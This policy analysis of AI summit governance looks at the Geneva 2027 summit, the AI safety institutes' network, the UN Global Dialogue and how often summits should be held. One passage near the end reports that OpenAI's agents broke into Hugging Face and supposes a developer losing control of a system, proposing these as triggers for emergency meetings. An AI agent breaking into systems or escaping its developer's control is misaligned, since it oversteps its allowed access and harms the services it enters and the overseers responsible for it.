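Banking supervision is a better example than the G20. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Andrey (2026), a Green member of the Swiss parliament, argues that Geneva could become for AI what Basel is for banks. A committee of banking supervisors has met in Basel since 1974, with a small secretariat made up largely of staff on loan from its members. Its standards have no legal force, but governments write them into national law. The comparison is limited because banking supervisors could already shut down a bank when they started meeting, while most AI safety institutes can't stop a company from releasing a model.

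### How much of the Oxford plan governments have followed

The memo, published in January 2025, set out a timetable for governments to name the next three hosts and begin setting up the secretariat within six months, then agree on membership and handover procedures within a year.

| Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choose hosts two years ahead | Largely followed: Switzerland came forward two years ahead, and the Emirates were already down for 2028 in February 2026 |
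| Bidding by core-group members in regional turns | Not followed; Switzerland isn't in the suggested core group |
| A troika of hosts | Informal: Switzerland worked with India and plans to work with the Emirates |
| A small retained team | Not followed |
| Yearly summits | Roughly: 12 months from Paris to New Delhi, then 16 to Geneva |
| An interim meeting of the core group | Not followed, since there is no core group |
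| Regular contact with the UN | Partly: the Geneva summit will take place next to a UN agency's event |

Governments have adopted the parts of the memo that cost nothing and take no power from the host. The memo may have had little influence even on these, because a country needs about two years to prepare to host a global summit.

### Geneva 2027

The Geneva summit will run for two days, 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government expects the core summit to cost about CHF 6 million, according to *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bundesrates für Geneva AI Summit 2027* in the Swiss computer magazine PCtipp. Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* reports that this is low compared with earlier summits and that the government saved money by dropping the leaders' meeting. Switzerland will mainly invite the ministers responsible for AI and representatives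 of all previous hosts. Rösti defends the choice as a way to have "concrete" discussions, according to Cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026).

He may be right about the discussions, since a digital minister usually knows the subject better than a president. But a summit without leaders is a weaker deadline, because officials work hardest on what their own head of government will announce. Chief executives may also send deputies if no president is coming. Switzerland could make up for some of this by asking leaders to join a short online session, as South Korea and Britain did in 2024.

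Companies will pay part of the cost of the summit. Under the government's rule, financial contributions give sponsors no influence over the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. The rule doesn't cover the benefits sponsors usually want, such as a speaking slot or a dinner with ministers, and it can't remove the influence companies have because the host wants their investment. The government could publish each sponsor's name, the amount it paid and what it received in return, so that outsiders can judge whether the rule worked.

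Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, has overall charge of the preparations as the government's delegate. Her tasks are to help shape the summit's direction, bring in senior people and suggest initiatives. Many governments fund CERN together, so running it is useful experience for starting joint research. The communications ministry leads the work inside the government, with help from the foreign and economics ministries. Gianotti has no mandate to commit other governments, so Swiss diplomats will still have to settle the text.

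Rösti said Switzerland wanted to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue on AI, according to NDTV. In Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026), he described one such process, a joint declaration that the 2028 summit in the Emirates would develop further. This would be new for the series, in which each host has written its own text. It will work only if the Emirates agree early and the Geneva text contains something specific enough to develop.

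In October 2026 members of all six groups in the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, said that being a good host of the 2027 Geneva AI summit was not enough, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. They asked the government for more resources and for results that others can verify. In November the government said it was ready to accept their motions, which would instruct it to work for coordinated minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models. It gave no reasons, according to Cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. It had just rejected a motion to use the summit to start work on a legally binding agreement, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

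Andrey, who helped to write the successful demand, thinks it has made the government want a bigger result. But Rösti still wants minimal regulation. Both chambers of parliament must approve a motion before it binds the government, so a binding instruction may not come until spring 2027, when negotiators should already be exchanging drafts.

Holding the meeting next to AI for Good mostly helps small delegations, which can attend both events on one trip. It will also bring in engineers and charities that wouldn't travel for a ministers' meeting. The danger is that robots and start-ups get the press coverage and ministers spend the two days touring exhibition stands.

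### The network of AI safety institutes

The institutes have kept working together through these changes of host. Their network has met every year since it began in San Francisco in November 2024, and it still has the same ten members.

For that meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and compared their results. Later exercises covered models' behaviour in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and then AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. When two institutes get different scores for one model, they can check whether the prompts, the settings or the graders caused the difference. Without this work, a company could dismiss a bad result from one country by pointing to a good one from another.

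In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", as does the American institute's new name. Dropping the word may have been necessary to keep the United States in, but it also makes the network less likely to tell ministers that a model is too dangerous to release.

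Unlike the summits, the network has a government whose job is to keep the others in touch. It also needs few decisions from ministers, which probably helped it survive the change of administration in Washington. Some of the members' joint work does not depend on the network, though. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024, before the Seoul summit, to test models together, so the network mainly benefits members such as Kenya that had no such agreement.

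The summits are also becoming less connected to the network. The first three summit hosts are members, but India, Switzerland and the Emirates are not, so later hosts can't count on having their own experts in the room when the institutes decide how to test frontier models. Switzerland could ask the network to meet in Geneva the day before the summit and give ministers a short joint account of its test results.

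### Small meetings beside large ones

The network usually meets alongside a research conference. In San Diego it met alongside NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and in 2026 it met in Seoul alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. According to UK AISI, industry and civil society groups joined the discussions in Seoul. Other organisers hold meetings alongside political events. AI Safety Connect, which brings together officials, company staff and researchers, held its first meeting alongside the Paris summit and another in New York during the 2025 UN General Assembly.

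Holding a one-day meeting alongside an event that 40 participants are already attending saves 80 working days and CHF 100,000 if each would otherwise have spent two days and CHF 2,500 on travel. People who would refuse a separate trip may also come for a morning.

An organiser who holds a small meeting alongside a larger event gives up control over the date and who is in town. Machine learning conferences attract people who build and test models, whereas the General Assembly attracts diplomats, so the choice of event largely determines what the small meeting can discuss. Participants also tend to leave early for something more important. Sensitive dialogues between rivals therefore need their own time and place, but a side meeting is enough to compare test methods or prepare a draft.

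### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel in August 2025. The dialogue covers civilian uses of AI. The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report for the dialogue, but they don't recommend particular policies.

The first session opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), a Swiss television report. If each country spoke for five minutes, the speeches would take more than 14 hours. A meeting of this size can show what most governments want and let those speak that no host would have invited to a small summit. It is poorly suited to settling how a few companies should test their models, and the General Assembly did not design it to negotiate binding rules.

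In principle, the work divides well. The UN hears everyone, the institutes develop the tests, and the summits get promises from the governments and companies that build frontier AI. The International AI Safety Report has already narrowed its scope to avoid overlapping with the UN panel.

The meetings have divided the work less neatly. The New Delhi declaration took up the UN's subject without mentioning the dialogue or the panel, and DFRLab sees this omission as a sign that parallel efforts may develop in isolation. Thomas Schneider, a senior Swiss diplomat, is less worried, and says in *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026) that the world will have to live with a certain complexity. He points out that no single institution governs engines, and that countries have agreed on common rules for aircraft more than for cars, which mostly stay in one place. Frontier models are more like aircraft, since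 a few companies make them and they cross borders easily. His comparison therefore supports giving them one main forum, even if many others deal with the uses of AI.

The forums compete for people's time. The UN dialogue opened in the same week of July 2026 as the machine learning conference in Seoul, so an institute with a small staff had to choose between them. The second UN session is due in New York in 2027, the same year as the Geneva summit. Large countries can send a team to each, but a ministry with two AI specialists can't, and it may prefer the UN, where every country has an equal vote.

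Velasco and colleagues suggest aligning the schedules and sharing information. A host could go further and drop from its own agenda anything the UN dialogue can handle equally well. It could also invite the dialogue's co-chairs to present the requests of countries outside the summit's core discussions, and reply to each request in writing.

### Yearly summits and fast-moving technology

The gap between summits has grown each time, while AI has been improving quickly. If the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four months, as assumed in the table, it grows by a factor of 2^(g/4) over a gap of g months.

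| Gap | Months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | 7 | 3.4 times |
| Seoul to Paris | 9 | 4.8 times |
| Paris to New Delhi | 12 | 8 times |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 16 | 16 times |

Four months may even be too slow for 2026, given how far coding agents advanced during the year.

Holding summits more often would not solve this. The memo warned that summits held roughly every six to nine months, as they were then, could become repetitive and do little to carry out old promises if they had no staff. More frequent summits would also be harder for poorer countries to attend. Most of the new Seoul frameworks appeared just before the deadline, so an extra summit before then would have had little to review.

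Velasco and colleagues propose a better answer, an interim meeting where a core group of ministers and technical experts would look at new evidence and check progress between summits. A meeting halfway between the New Delhi and Geneva summits would have fallen in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ministers could have asked what had gone wrong and whether other developers had the same weakness. Instead, the summit series had nothing scheduled for another eight months, and the US and Chinese governments discussed AI incidents between themselves.

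Even a six-month wait is long after a serious incident, so governments could also agree in advance on what would trigger a meeting. If a developer lost control of a system outside its own network, for example, the host would have to convene the core group online within two weeks. Governments might object that this would produce false alarms and expose their companies. The host could limit both problems by keeping the call private and inviting only officials who already have the details.

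Andrey wants the Geneva summit itself to make the difference because, as he rightly notes, AI systems now grow more powerful in weeks and months. Two days of talks can't keep up with that pace, but ministers in Geneva could set a date for an interim meeting in December 2027, name the officials who will attend, and agree on what would trigger an earlier meeting.
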